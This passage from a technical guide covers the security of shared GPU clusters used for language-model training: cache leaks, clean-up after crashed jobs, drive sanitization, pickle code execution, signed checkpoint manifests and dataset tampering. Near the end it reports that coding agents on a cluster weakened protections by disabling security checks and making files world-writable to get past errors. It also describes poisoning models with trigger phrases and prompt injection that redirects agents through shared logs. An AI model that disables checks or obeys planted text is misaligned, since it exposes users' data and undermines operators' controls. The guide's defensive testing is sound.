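If the cache reveals nothing, D should be close to zero. Gu and colleagues used a strict threshold, a probability of one in 100 million that chance alone would produce the result. With 250 measurements of each kind, D must reach about 0.27 to meet it. An operator testing one cache can use a threshold of one in a thousand, which lowers the required D to about 0.17, and so detect weaker leaks.

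The operator then runs the same test with tenant 1 making both requests. The timings should differ clearly, since a tenant can reuse its own entries. If they don't, the measurements are too noisy to prove that the tenants are separate. Gu and colleagues had this problem with DeepSeek, which keeps its KV cache on disk. They found no difference in timing even when the service reported reusing cached text, so they used those reports instead and confirmed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

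To test deduplication for leaks, tenant 1 writes a random file of at least 22 MB. Tenant 2 writes an identical file and a different random file of the same size, forcing each to disk, and compares the write times and the changes in free space. Tenant 2 should repeat this with new files until the averages settle. There should be no consistent difference between the identical file and the different one.

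To test whether the page cache is flushed between tenants, the operator runs a job that reads a large file, ends the job and assigns the node to the second tenant. An administrator uses the Linux tool `fincore` to count how many of the file's pages are in memory, once before the flush and again after it, before the new job starts. The first count should be well above zero, which confirms that `fincore` can detect the file's cached pages, and the second should be zero.

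## Clearing temporary storage after a job

Besides the page cache, a finished job may leave data in temporary directories, on the node's drives and in GPU memory, where the node's next tenant could find it. Clean-up also has to work after a crash, which usually leaves more behind than a normal exit. Large training jobs crash often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, while training its largest Llama 3 model.

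### What a crashed job leaves behind

Suppose the hypothetical company is training on 60 nodes. Each node first unpacks a container image into /tmp and copies some dataset shards to its local drives. During training, the data-loading programs pass batches to the training program through /dev/shm. For each 14 TB checkpoint, every node stages about 233 GB in /dev/shm and then writes it to scratch. Halfway through a save, the training program on one node attempts an invalid memory access, and Linux terminates it. The other nodes cannot continue without it, so the whole job fails.

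| Place | What may remain | Does restarting the node remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| /tmp and /var/tmp | Unpacked container images, fragments of datasets | Depends on the system's settings |
| /dev/shm and other shared memory | Part of the latest checkpoint, batches of training data | Yes |
| Node-local drives | Dataset shards, copies of checkpoints | No |
| GPU memory | Weights, optimizer state, the last batch | Usually, if the power goes off |
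| Core dumps | The memory of the crashed program | No |
| Scratch | An incomplete checkpoint, logs | No |
| Snapshots and backups | Old versions of files, including deleted ones | No |

A core dump is a file in which Linux saves a crashed program's memory so that developers can find the fault. A training program's core dump can include weights, training text and any key the program uses to encrypt its checkpoints. Linux may write the dump to the job's working directory on scratch or to a system directory that users rarely check. If the operating system crashes, some sites save a dump of kernel memory, which could contain the master key for an encrypted Lustre directory. Sites should turn off both kinds of dump on nodes that handle sensitive data, or let only administrators read them and delete them within days.

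An incomplete checkpoint is also easy to miss. A program that deletes old checkpoints may work from a list of completed ones and skip a directory that a crash left half-written. That directory could still hold 7 TB, including about half of the model's weights. Clean-up rules should therefore select checkpoint directories by age and owner, whether or not the save finished.

A snapshot is a read-only record of a file system at one moment. If the company deletes the incomplete checkpoint at noon, that morning's snapshot still contains it. At a site that keeps snapshots for 14 days and backups for 90, the last copy disappears about three months after the company deletes the file. The asset inventory should give that later date.

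### Why a job cannot reliably clean up after itself

Many users set their job script to run a clean-up command whenever it exits. This works after a normal finish and after many errors. But when a job reaches its time limit, Slurm signals its programs to stop and, 30 seconds later by default, kills them with a second signal that no program can intercept. Linux sends the same kill signal when a node runs out of memory. If that signal kills the script, the clean-up command never runs. Even when the command starts, 30 seconds may be too short to delete millions of small files.

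The scheduler can clean up instead. Slurm can run a script called the Prolog before each job and another called the Epilog after it. According to the *Prolog and Epilog Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, the Slurm service on each node runs the Prolog, normally as root. The same service runs the Epilog, so clean-up there does not depend on the job's own programs. If the node loses power, the Epilog doesn't run either, so a site needs to run the same clean-up when a node starts, before it accepts any jobs.

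Slurm also has TaskProlog and TaskEpilog scripts, which run as the user, but they are the wrong place for clean-up that protects other tenants. Dixon (2021) pointed out in *Drain node from TaskProlog / TaskEpilog* that Slurm takes a node out of service if the Prolog or Epilog fails, but not if a task script does.

### The clean-up procedure

Files are easiest to clear when each job has its own temporary directories. Slurm's `namespace/tmpfs` plugin gives every job a private /tmp and /dev/shm. According to the *job_container.conf* manual page for version 25.11, the plugin creates these directories under a location called `BasePath` and removes their files when the job completes. The plugin also hides the file names from other users, which closes one of the leaks that remained in the Lincoln Laboratory design.

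To turn the plugin on, an administrator adds `NamespaceType=namespace/tmpfs` and `PrologFlags=Contain` to Slurm's main configuration file. The settings for the directories go in `job_container.conf`:

| Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `AutoBasePath=true` | Creates the base directory if it doesn't exist |
| `BasePath=/var/nvme/storage` | Puts the private directories on the local drive |
| `Dirs=/tmp,/var/tmp,/dev/shm` | Lists the directories to make private |

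By default, the plugin leaves /var/tmp shared. One of the manual's examples adds /var/tmp but omits /dev/shm, so a site that copies it would probably leave shared memory open to all jobs. Changing these settings can disrupt running jobs, so the administrator should clear the node of jobs first. SchedMD's *job_container/tmpfs*, which describes the plugin under its older name, suggests running `srun ls -al /tmp` as a quick check. The directory should be empty and belong to the user who submitted the job.

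The plugin deletes files but does not wipe them. It also does not cover GPU memory, core dumps or other directories on the local drives. If only one tenant uses the node at a time, the Epilog can clear the rest in this order:

1. Kill every process that belongs to the old tenant. A surviving process could write new files after the clean-up.
2. Unmount the tenant's file systems. If a shared directory is still mounted inside a temporary one, a command that deletes the temporary directory can delete the shared files too.
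3. Erase local files, shared memory and core dumps, destroy the key of any encrypted local volume, and reset the GPUs.
4. Flush the page cache.
5. Check that no process, mount, file or shared-memory segment remains and that almost all GPU memory is free.
6. If any step failed, exit with an error so that Slurm drains the node, which means that it sends no more jobs there.

The first step, killing the job's processes, can fail because a process waiting for a storage server may not die until the server responds. Raines (2024) reported in *Randomly draining nodes* that about five nodes a day were drained because Slurm could not kill a job's processes within the 180 seconds the site allowed. Staff then logged in to each node and ran a script to find the remaining processes.

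Erasing files can fail too. *Epilog error* (Ratnasamy, 2026) describes an Epilog that sometimes could not remove a job's scratch directory because of a Linux permission error. The files eventually disappeared, but the node stayed out of service. Administrators can have the system retry the clean-up after a few minutes and return the node to service automatically only if every check passes. This is safer than making the Epilog ignore such errors, which may be tempting because idle GPU nodes are expensive.

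The Prolog should repeat the checks in case the node restarted or something else changed after the Epilog ran. CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, documents that when a Prolog fails in its Slurm service, Slurm drains the node and puts the job back in the queue, on hold by default. This delays the next tenant's job but prevents it from starting on a node that failed the check.

### Clearing GPU memory

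Prout and colleagues explain that a GPU cannot detect when the scheduler has assigned it to another user, so the previous job's data can remain in its memory and registers. Lincoln Laboratory runs the GPU vendor's clearing steps in its Epilog. In their 2025 draft of the HPC overlay, Guo and colleagues advise sites to clear user data from GPUs and other accelerators before the next user gets them.

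On NVIDIA GPUs, an administrator can reset the GPU with `nvidia-smi --gpu-reset`. The command works only when no program is using the GPU, which is another reason to kill leftover processes first. NVIDIA offers it as a way to clear a GPU's state without restarting the machine, not as a sanitization method, so a site should test whether a reset removes old data on its hardware.

Clearing GPUs between jobs does not protect tenants who use the same GPU at the same time. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The affected GPUs did not clear local memory, a small, fast on-chip memory that holds intermediate results, between programs. An attacker's program could therefore read values that another user's program had left there.

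To demonstrate the leak, the researchers ran a language model with seven billion parameters on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. A second program collected about 5.5 MB of leaked data each time the GPU ran part of the model's computation, or about 181 MB per query. Because the model was public, they could use its final layer to turn the leaked values back into words, and they reconstructed the model's answers with high accuracy.

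Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 MacBook Air was still vulnerable at the time of disclosure. Qualcomm and Imagination issued software fixes for some products. AMD, whose affected products included data-centre GPUs, announced a mode that stops programs from sharing the GPU and clears leftover data between them, but administrators have to turn it on.

Trail of Bits did not find the leak on the NVIDIA GPUs it tested, and most large AI clusters use NVIDIA hardware. A site with AMD GPUs should turn on the new mode or avoid running two tenants' programs on one GPU. Even if each GPU serves only one tenant at a time, the site should check that its reset clears local memory as well as main memory.

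### Why deleting a file does not erase it

Ordinary deletion leaves a file's contents on the drive until something replaces them. Deletion usually stops ordinary users from reading those contents, because the file system does not return old contents when a program reads space it has not written to. But root can read the drive directly, and so can anyone who later obtains it.

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2), which replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025, defines sanitization as making access to data infeasible for a given level of effort. It drops most of the earlier instructions for particular technologies and recommends following IEEE 2883, a technical standard for erasing storage, or another approved standard.

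| Method | What it does | Main weakness on flash drives |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes the name and frees the space | The contents remain |
| Overwriting | Writes new data to every address the computer can use | Old data can survive in spare cells |
| Drive sanitize command | Tells the drive to erase all its storage | The manufacturer may have implemented it badly |
| Cryptographic erase | Destroys the key to encrypted data | Any surviving copy of the key defeats it |

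In the July 2025 draft, NIST calls ordinary overwriting "clear", which protects against someone reading the drive through its normal connection. A properly implemented sanitize command or cryptographic erase can achieve "purge", which also protects against advanced laboratory techniques. The draft advises against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times because the extra passes add very little protection.

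Overwriting is unreliable on flash drives because they cannot change data in place. When a computer overwrites part of a file, the drive writes the new version to different cells and erases the old ones later. Drives also have spare cells that the computer cannot address, and these may contain old data.

In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues measured how much data remains on solid-state drives after erasure (*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*). They wrote recognizable patterns to the drives, applied an erasure method, then took the drives apart and read the memory chips directly. Their equipment cost about $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200.

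Overwriting a single file never worked reliably. On drives that used SATA, the standard connection at the time, between 4% and 75% of the file's contents remained. Overwriting the whole drive twice usually removed everything, but one drive still held about 1% of its data after 20 overwrites.

Built-in erase commands were better but not dependable. Eight of the 12 drives reported supporting one, and Wei and colleagues could check the result on seven. Four erased their data reliably. Two worked only under certain conditions, though they correctly reported their failures. The last reported success, but all its data remained and a computer could still open its file system.

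These were consumer products, now 15 years old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current data-centre drives. Flash drives still move data between cells and keep spare capacity, though, so overwriting fails for the same reason.

Under NIST's 2025 draft, a site can normally verify a sanitize command by checking that it finished without errors and that the drive is healthy. The site does not have to read samples from the drive. The faulty drive in the 2011 tests reported success, so it could have passed this check. After sanitizing drives, a site should therefore read back part of at least one drive of each model and firmware version.

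### How long it takes to clear 30.72 TB

A GPU server with eight 3.84 TB flash drives has 30.72 TB of local storage. If the drives can together write 40 GB/s, overwriting all of it takes about 13 minutes:

30,720 GB ÷ 40 GB/s = 768 seconds

On 60 such nodes with eight GPUs each, one pass takes about 102 GPU-hours every time the cluster changes tenants. It also wears out the drives. If a drive is rated for one full write per day for five years, a node that changes tenants several times a day would exceed that rating through clean-up alone.

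The overwrite can also miss a lot of data. The drives that Wei and colleagues tested had 6–25% more flash memory than their advertised capacity. At those proportions, the server would have 1.8 to 7.7 TB of flash memory that the computer could not address directly, roughly enough for one to four copies of the company's 2 TB of weights.

Cryptographic erase takes moments on a drive of any size. When a job starts, the node creates a random key, keeps it only in memory and uses it to encrypt everything the job writes to the local drives. The Epilog then closes the encrypted volume and wipes the key. If the power fails, the key is lost with everything else in memory, so the method works even when the Epilog cannot run. The spare cells contain only encrypted data, and the site does not have to trust the drive's own erase command. Memory chips can hold data briefly after losing power, but an attacker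 would need to reach the machine immediately to exploit this.

Destroying the key makes encrypted data unreadable only if no copy of the key survives. LUKS, the usual Linux system for disk encryption, stores an encrypted copy of the key on the drive, and a flash drive may keep an old version of that copy after software overwrites the current one. For temporary storage, keeping the key only in memory is safer. The site also has to stop Linux from saving the key in a core dump or in swap space, the part of a drive that Linux uses when memory runs short.

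NIST's draft warns against relying on cryptographic erase if the drive held sensitive data before encryption began, or if nobody knows whether it did. A site should therefore sanitize a used drive once before adopting this method. Buyers of self-encrypting drives should also ask how the drives handle defects where keys are stored. The draft's sample statement from an imaginary manufacturer describes a drive that can still report success after finding such a defect.

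On a shared parallel file system, cryptographic erase is often the only practical choice. One tenant's files are spread over many drives that also hold other tenants' data, and a drive's sanitize command normally erases everything on it. If the company encrypts each training run with a separate Lustre key, destroying that key also makes any encrypted copies in snapshots and backups unreadable. But the company must also destroy the backups of the key, and after that it cannot recover a checkpoint it deleted by mistake.

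A failed drive may be unable to run an erase command even though its chips are still readable. A magnetic eraser will not help, because the data survived on every flash chip that Wei and colleagues tried to erase with one. If the drive held unencrypted weights, the operator should have it destroyed instead of returning it under warranty. For each drive that leaves the cluster, the operator should record the serial number, the sanitization method, the result and who checked it.

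### What the NIST controls cover

Two controls in NIST's catalogue apply to leftover data. SC-4 requires an organization to keep one user's information from reaching the next user of a shared resource. It does not cover the remains of deleted data, according to CSF Tools' *SC-4*, an online copy of the control. MP-6 covers those remains and requires organizations to sanitize storage media before disposal or release for reuse.

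MP-6 and SC-4 may both fail to cover a local drive that passes from one cloud customer to the next. The operator could argue that MP-6 does not apply yet because the drive never left its possession, and that SC-4 does not cover deleted files. The 2025 draft from Guo and colleagues adds its guidance about accelerators to SC-4 but leaves MP-6 unchanged. A customer with valuable data should therefore have a contract that requires the operator to sanitize local drives between customers and names an acceptable method.

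### Earlier customers' files on rented servers

Well-documented cases of rented GPU servers still holding an earlier customer's files are hard to find. The clearest public examples involve ordinary rented servers, but the same mistakes could happen on GPU servers.

In 2012, the security company Context rented virtual servers from four providers and found remains of other customers' data on servers from two of them, Rackspace and VPS.net. Those two had assigned disk space to new customers without wiping it, so Context could read the old data from the raw disk.

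A similar problem affected DigitalOcean in 2013. Customers who deleted a server through the company's API had to set an option to have the drive wiped. Some did not, and later customers could recover their data. DigitalOcean then made wiping the default. The original design relied on departing customers, who might not know about the option, to prevent the next customer from exploiting data left on the drive.

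GPU clouds may have the same problem without it being publicly reported, because few customers search the raw drives of a server they have just rented, and those who find something may tell only the provider. Customers can encrypt local storage from the first write, as Alnasir suggests for temporary clinical data, so that their files stay unreadable even if the provider forgets to wipe them.

### Deleting old files without losing needed ones

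Scratch systems fill up unless someone deletes old files, and the same deletion reduces the number of forgotten checkpoints that an intruder could find. Several research centres publish automatic rules:

| Site | When the site may delete a file |
|---|---|
| Texas Advanced Computing Center | After 10 days without access |
| CSCS in Switzerland | After 30 days without access |
| NERSC in California | After 8 weeks without access |
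| Stanford's Sherlock cluster | After 90 days without a change to its contents |

The event that resets the timer matters as much as the timer's length. Tokenized shards never change after a team creates them, so under Stanford's rule they could be deleted on day 91 of a training run that reads them every day. A rule based on access would keep them, but it could also keep an abandoned checkpoint indefinitely if some program regularly reads the whole directory. Under a 10-day rule, the hypothetical company would have to copy its milestone checkpoints elsewhere soon after writing them.

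None of these rules guarantees that sensitive data disappears on time. A site may delete files later than its rule allows, and an ordinary purge does not sanitize the drives. The company should set its own deletion date for each checkpoint and rely on the site's purge only to remove any it misses.

Automatic deletion can also destroy files that people still need. In December 2021, Kyoto University lost about 77 TB of research data from its supercomputer's Lustre file system. The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), had modified a backup script that was supposed to delete log files more than 10 days old. HPE installed the new version while the old one was still running. Because the shell reads a script from disk while running it, the shell continued partway through the new version, where some variables had no values. The deletion command then removed users' files instead of logs.

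The script deleted about 34 million files belonging to 14 research groups over roughly 43 hours. For four of the groups, the university could not restore the data from backup. HPE accepted full responsibility.

Installing the new script as a separate file and then renaming it to replace the old one would have let the old version finish safely. Setting the shell to stop when a variable has no value would probably have prevented the deletion. An alert on unusually large deletions would also have helped, because the script removed an average of about 1.8 TB an hour for nearly two days.

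When purging scratch storage, a site can move old files to a directory that only root can open, then delete them a week later. Other tenants lose access immediately, and the owner has time to report a mistake. This delay suits checkpoints, but not data that the site must legally erase at once. On a compute node, the site can delete temporary files as soon as each job ends, if users know that everything there will be deleted. The next tenant may need the node within minutes, and the original data should still be on shared storage.

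### A marker-file test with a forced crash

The operator creates two test tenants and reserves one node. Tenant 1 runs a job that writes a different random marker to each place in the first table of this section, including GPU memory, so a later match shows which place leaked. While the job is still running, the operator confirms that the search program can find every marker on the node and on scratch.

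The operator then ends the job in four ways, writing new markers each time:

| How the job ends | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Normal exit | Routine clean-up |
| A forced kill of all its processes | Clean-up that does not depend on the job script |
| A deliberate program crash during a checkpoint save | Core dumps and incomplete checkpoints |
| A power cut to the node | Clean-up when the node starts |

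After each run, tenant 2 starts a job on the same node and searches everywhere it can reach, as root if tenants normally have root access. To check GPU memory, its program reserves almost all of it and searches it before writing anything. Tenant 2 should find no markers.

The operator also searches the raw local drives. If the site only deletes files, the search will probably find some markers, so the site learns what someone with root access could recover. If the site encrypts local storage with a new key for each job, the search should find none. The search cannot reach the drives' spare cells, but those should also contain only encrypted data.

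Next, the operator looks for the core dump and the incomplete checkpoint and records when the site will delete each one. The operator also lists the snapshots and backups that contain the scratch marker, then searches for the marker again the day after the last of them should expire.

In the last test, an administrator makes the clean-up fail on purpose. They use `chattr +i` to lock a marker file on the local drive so that even root cannot delete it, then end the job. The Epilog should report an error, Slurm should drain the node, and tenant 2's waiting job should not start there.

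## Preventing tampering with datasets and checkpoints

Encryption and clean-up mainly stop people from reading files. Someone who can write to a dataset or checkpoint directory can still ruin a training run or change how the finished model behaves. Write access can also let someone steal weights they aren't allowed to read, because files in some formats run code when a program loads them.

### Files that run code when loaded

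Many Python programs save data with pickle, Python's standard module for storing objects in files. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and some of them make Python call a named function. Ordinary pickle loading does not check that the function is harmless, so whoever writes the file can choose code that runs under the account of whoever loads it. PyTorch, the most common library for training language models, has long used pickle inside its checkpoint files.

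Suppose a thief has the password of one of the hypothetical company's 25 outside labellers. The labeller's account can write to the directory of labelled data but cannot open a checkpoint. The thief replaces a pickle file of labels with one that also contains code. When the training lead's job loads the labels, the code runs with the training lead's permissions, which include reading every checkpoint. Its requests to the storage server look like ordinary requests from an authorized user. Encryption does not prevent this, because the job has already loaded the key.

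On Linux, an attacker with write access to a directory can usually delete a file there and put another in its place, even without permission to edit the original.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid this problem. A safetensors file begins with a short header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each array of numbers, and the rest of the file contains the numbers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that the format allows only weights and one block of descriptive text.

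| | Pickle | safetensors |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Numbers and a description of their layout |
| Runs code by design | Yes | No |
| What it can store | Almost any Python object | Arrays of numbers and short text notes |
| Reveals altered weights | No | No |

Pickle is still used partly because a full checkpoint contains arrays along with other data, such as the training schedule and the run's position in the dataset. A team can store the arrays in safetensors and the other data in a plain text format such as JSON. It should check whether its training software still writes any pickle files, because some checkpoint formats use pickle only for a small index file. Models may also come with Python files that define their architecture, and safetensors does not make those files safe.

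### A safe mode that failed

PyTorch tried to make pickle safer with a loading option, `weights_only=True`, which is meant to accept only the instructions needed to rebuild weights. According to the advisory in OSV's *PyTorch*, people used this option for protection because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe, but a malicious file could still run commands.

This flaw, CVE-2025-32434, became public in April 2025. It affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixes it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

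The same mode failed again nine months later. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a malicious checkpoint could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) lists version 2.10.0 as the fix.

Teams should install the updates, but two failures in a year are a good reason not to rely on this mode for files from strangers. A team that needs an old pickle checkpoint can convert it to safetensors in an isolated job with no network connection, keys or access to other files, so that any malicious code in the checkpoint has nothing to steal.

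Changing the checkpoint format does not protect the programs that process datasets. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, began with a malicious dataset, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Jobs that unpack or convert outside data therefore need to be isolated too.

### Poisoning a shared dataset

An attacker can also alter a dataset without running any code. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes training examples so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. For instance, the model might behave normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase.

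In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attack requires. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text. With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish when a prompt contained the phrase, but the attack was unreliable with 100.

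The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. At 4 bytes per token, they would take up about 1.7 MB. One tokenized file from the Apertus project was about 22 GB, so the whole attack would fit in less than 0.01% of a single file.

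The experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and measure. It does not show that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to leak data or write insecure code, and later training might weaken the effect. Still, a team should not assume that a dataset is safe just because an attacker could change only a tiny part of it.

Poisoning data in shared storage also bypasses defences that work against poisoned web pages. Teams usually filter and deduplicate text before tokenizing it, so those checks miss any changes an attacker later makes to the tokenized files. People are also unlikely to notice the changes, since few of them look at files that contain only numbers.

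### The ByteDance case

The best-known accusation of sabotage inside an AI company concerns ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In a memo of November 5, 2024, ByteDance alleged that an intern, unhappy with how the company allocated resources, had tampered with code in June and July and significantly disrupted a research project's training. ByteDance had dismissed him in August. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the company then sued him for 8 million yuan, plus expenses and a public apology.

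TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) describes an online message claiming that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the claimed losses a gross exaggeration. TechNode also repeats a local media report that the intern used a vulnerability in Hugging Face to put destructive code into shared models. ByteDance has not confirmed that report, so the case is weak evidence about unsafe checkpoint formats.

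The first court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). In a podcast that month, the intern admitted making a colleague's jobs stop or hang about five times over ten days, but denied a longer campaign.

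Former colleagues then published a document alleging that the sabotage lasted more than four months and affected two projects. *双面田柯宇* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), retells their account and warns that it is one-sided. The intern had not responded to the new details when the article appeared.

The colleagues allege that the intern corrupted one project's text data in shared storage while leaving its average and other summary figures unchanged. The researcher in charge spent weeks looking for the fault and at one point suspected the file system. Training recovered after he downloaded the original data again and locked its permissions. The colleagues also say that the intern's scripts restored the old modification dates of the files they changed.

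No court has published a finding on these details. But the methods would work, and a team that checked only summary figures and file dates would miss them. Comparing the files with hashes recorded when they were created would reveal any change. It is unclear from the account whether the code altered the stored files or only the data in memory after loading. If it altered only the data in memory, the dataset's hashes would still match, so a team also needs hashes of its code and container images.

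In 2026, a Beijing court sentenced an engineer to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system, and ordered him to pay his company about 204,000 yuan. *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, describes the case, which involved deletion, as the city's first criminal case about damage to an AI model. Hashes can show that a file is missing but cannot restore it, so the team also needs a backup that the account writing the original cannot delete.

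### Text that misleads AI agents

Many cluster users now work through coding agents, AI systems that run commands and edit files for them. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen et al., 2026) measured activity on a Harvard research cluster from July 7 to August 1, 2026. People using agents made up 19.5% of observed users but submitted 55.8% of the jobs and used 42.7% of the GPU-hours.

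An agent reads logs, scripts and documentation to decide what to do next, and it can mistake text in those files for instructions from its user. Anyone who can write to a shared directory can therefore leave text there that redirects someone else's agent. The text can remain for weeks before an agent reads it.

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) calls an agent redirected in this way a "hijacked authorized agent". Suppose a user belongs to two projects and asks an agent to find out why a job failed in the first. Text in the job's log might lead the agent to read files from the second. File permissions would allow this because the user may read both projects' files, and the activity would look normal in the access logs.

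No one yet knows how often this would succeed on a real cluster. Li plans a benchmark called TaskBound but has not yet reported results. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) staged an attack through shared files, but they scripted the actions, so the test does not show how often a real model would obey. *INFUSE* (2026) covers 26,220 attack runs against 19 models, but its tasks do not involve clusters.

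The Harvard study instead measured agents' exposure to outside material. On the login nodes, 77.2% of people using agents had them fetch such material. Of these users, 58.1% had agents download code or software packages, and 15.6% had them search the web. Misleading text is therefore more likely to arrive in a setup script or README than in a search result.

Zheng and colleagues also saw agents weaken protections with no attacker involved, making files writable by everyone and turning off security checks to get past errors. In 3.5% of the commands that deleted a directory named by a variable, the variable had no value, the kind of mistake that destroyed 77 TB of data at Kyoto University. The researchers also found 127 exposed API keys.

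A site can limit the harm each agent can do by running it under an account with access to only one project. The operating system or storage server should enforce that limit, because an agent may ignore or work around a written rule. Agents that only analyse data don't need write access to the original dataset.

### The protective procedure

The hypothetical company can protect its datasets and checkpoints in five steps:

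1. **Use separate writer accounts.** One account writes datasets and another writes new checkpoints. A third copies finished checkpoints to a release directory that nobody else can change.
2. **Mount finished files read-only.** The server has to enforce this, because root on a compute node can undo a setting made there. Lustre's nodemap feature has a property for this, `readonly_mount`. Running jobs write their checkpoints to a separate directory.
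3. **Record a hash when creating each file.** The usual choice is SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. The program should hash the data while it is still in memory, because a hash calculated the next day would include any change made overnight.
4. **Sign a manifest.** A manifest lists every file in the checkpoint with its hash. The company signs it with a private key that the training job and storage administrators cannot use.
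5. **Verify before loading.** The loading program checks the signature and then the hashes, and stops if anything differs.

OpenSSF Model Signing, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, hashes all the files in a model's directory and signs the list of hashes, or manifest. Version 1.0 came out in April 2025. By default, the tool rejects a directory with an extra or missing file. It can sign with a company's own key or through Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to a login identity. Sigstore's public service records each signature in a public log, so a company that wants to keep a training run secret should use its own key.

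The signing service should check that each request comes from the expected job before signing the manifest. If it signs every manifest it receives, an intruder can get an altered checkpoint approved by submitting a manifest for it.

A signed record can also show how a team made a model. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that records the software environment and hashes of the dataset, model and results. The platform itself signs the record. The paper reports that this system reliably detects altered files and slows training very little. But it is a prototype that runs only a few approved kinds of training, because a user who could run any program might falsify the record, and few language-model teams could accept that restriction today.

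### Why a checksum beside the file is not enough

Many datasets come with a file of checksums, which are hashes used to detect damage. Checksums work well against failed drives and interrupted downloads, but an attacker who can write to both the dataset and this file can change the data and replace the old checksum with a matching one, so the check still passes.

An attacker who rewrites a signed manifest cannot produce a valid signature for it without the private key. The loading program needs a trusted copy of the matching public key to check the signature. If that key is in the same directory as the manifest, the attacker can replace it too, so it belongs in a read-only container image or in settings that a different account controls.

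| What the attacker controls | Checksum beside the file | Signed manifest |
|---|---|---|
| The data file only | Detects the change | Detects the change |
| The whole directory | Misses it | Detects the change |
| The signing key | May miss it | Misses it |
| The training program, before it saves | Misses it | Misses it |

A valid signature does not prove that a file is the right one. An attacker could replace today's checkpoint with last month's, which still has a valid signature. The manifest should therefore include the run name and step number, and the job should compare them with the ones it expects.

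If a job verifies a file on shared storage and opens it later, an attacker may be able to replace the file in between. The job can avoid this by copying the file into memory or onto a private local drive, then verifying and loading that copy.

### What it costs to hash 14 TB

A recent server processor with built-in SHA instructions can hash about 2 GB/s on one core. At that speed, one core needs almost two hours for a full 14 TB checkpoint:

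14,000 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 7,000 seconds

Hashing a whole checkpoint as one file with SHA-256 would barely finish in the two hours and thirteen minutes between Lablup's saves. SHA-256 has to process a file in order, so extra cores cannot speed up the hash of one large file. But a training run on 60 nodes with eight GPUs each can write the checkpoint as 480 files of about 29 GB and hash them in parallel.

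| Method | Data per core | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One core for the whole checkpoint | 14 TB | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| One core on each node | 233 GB | 1 minute 57 seconds |
| Eight cores on each node | 29 GB | 15 seconds |

The manifest then contains 480 hashes, or about 15 KB, which takes a fraction of a second to sign. The nodes can finish hashing from memory before the 56-second write ends. Even if training had to wait the full 15 seconds, the delay would be less than 0.2% of the time between saves.

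Storage speed limits how fast a job can load and verify the checkpoint. Reading 14 TB at 700 GB/s takes 20 seconds, and the nodes can hash the data as it arrives. Each node can verify a dataset shard the first time it reads it. One core can verify a 22 GB shard in 11 seconds, so the node can do this while it trains on the previous shard.

### A tampering test

The company should run these tests only on copies. It first loads an untouched copy to confirm that verification works, then makes one change at a time.

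| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Alter one byte of a checkpoint | The job stops before loading any weights |
| Alter one byte and recalculate the hash in the manifest | The job stops because the signature is invalid |
| Substitute an older checkpoint with a valid signature | The job stops because the step number is wrong |
| Add an unsigned file | The job stops |
| Substitute a pickle file that would create a harmless marker when loaded | The job stops and no marker appears |
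| Write to the dataset directory as root on a compute node | The storage server refuses |

To test an agent, the operator puts a harmless instruction in a job log, such as a request to create an empty file in a second test project, and then asks the agent to explain why the job failed. The file should not appear. The operator should repeat the test with several wordings because a model may respond differently each time. The operator should also try to create the file directly from the agent's account, to check whether the permissions would stop an agent that did follow the instruction.

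## Limiting copies and detecting theft

Hashes and signatures don't reveal the theft of a checkpoint, because copying it leaves the original unchanged. Nobody can prevent every unauthorized read, because a stolen account or a flaw in the file system may allow one. But the thief must also gather the files and move them out, and with a large model both are hard to do quickly or without being noticed.

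| Step | What the thief does | What can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the files | Opens every file that holds part of the weights | Tenant separation, encryption, approval before each access, fewer copies |
| Gather them | Combines the parts on one machine and often compresses them | Write access to approved directories only, alerts on large new files |
| Move them out | Sends them over the network or carries out a drive | Egress limits, approved destinations, checks on people and equipment |

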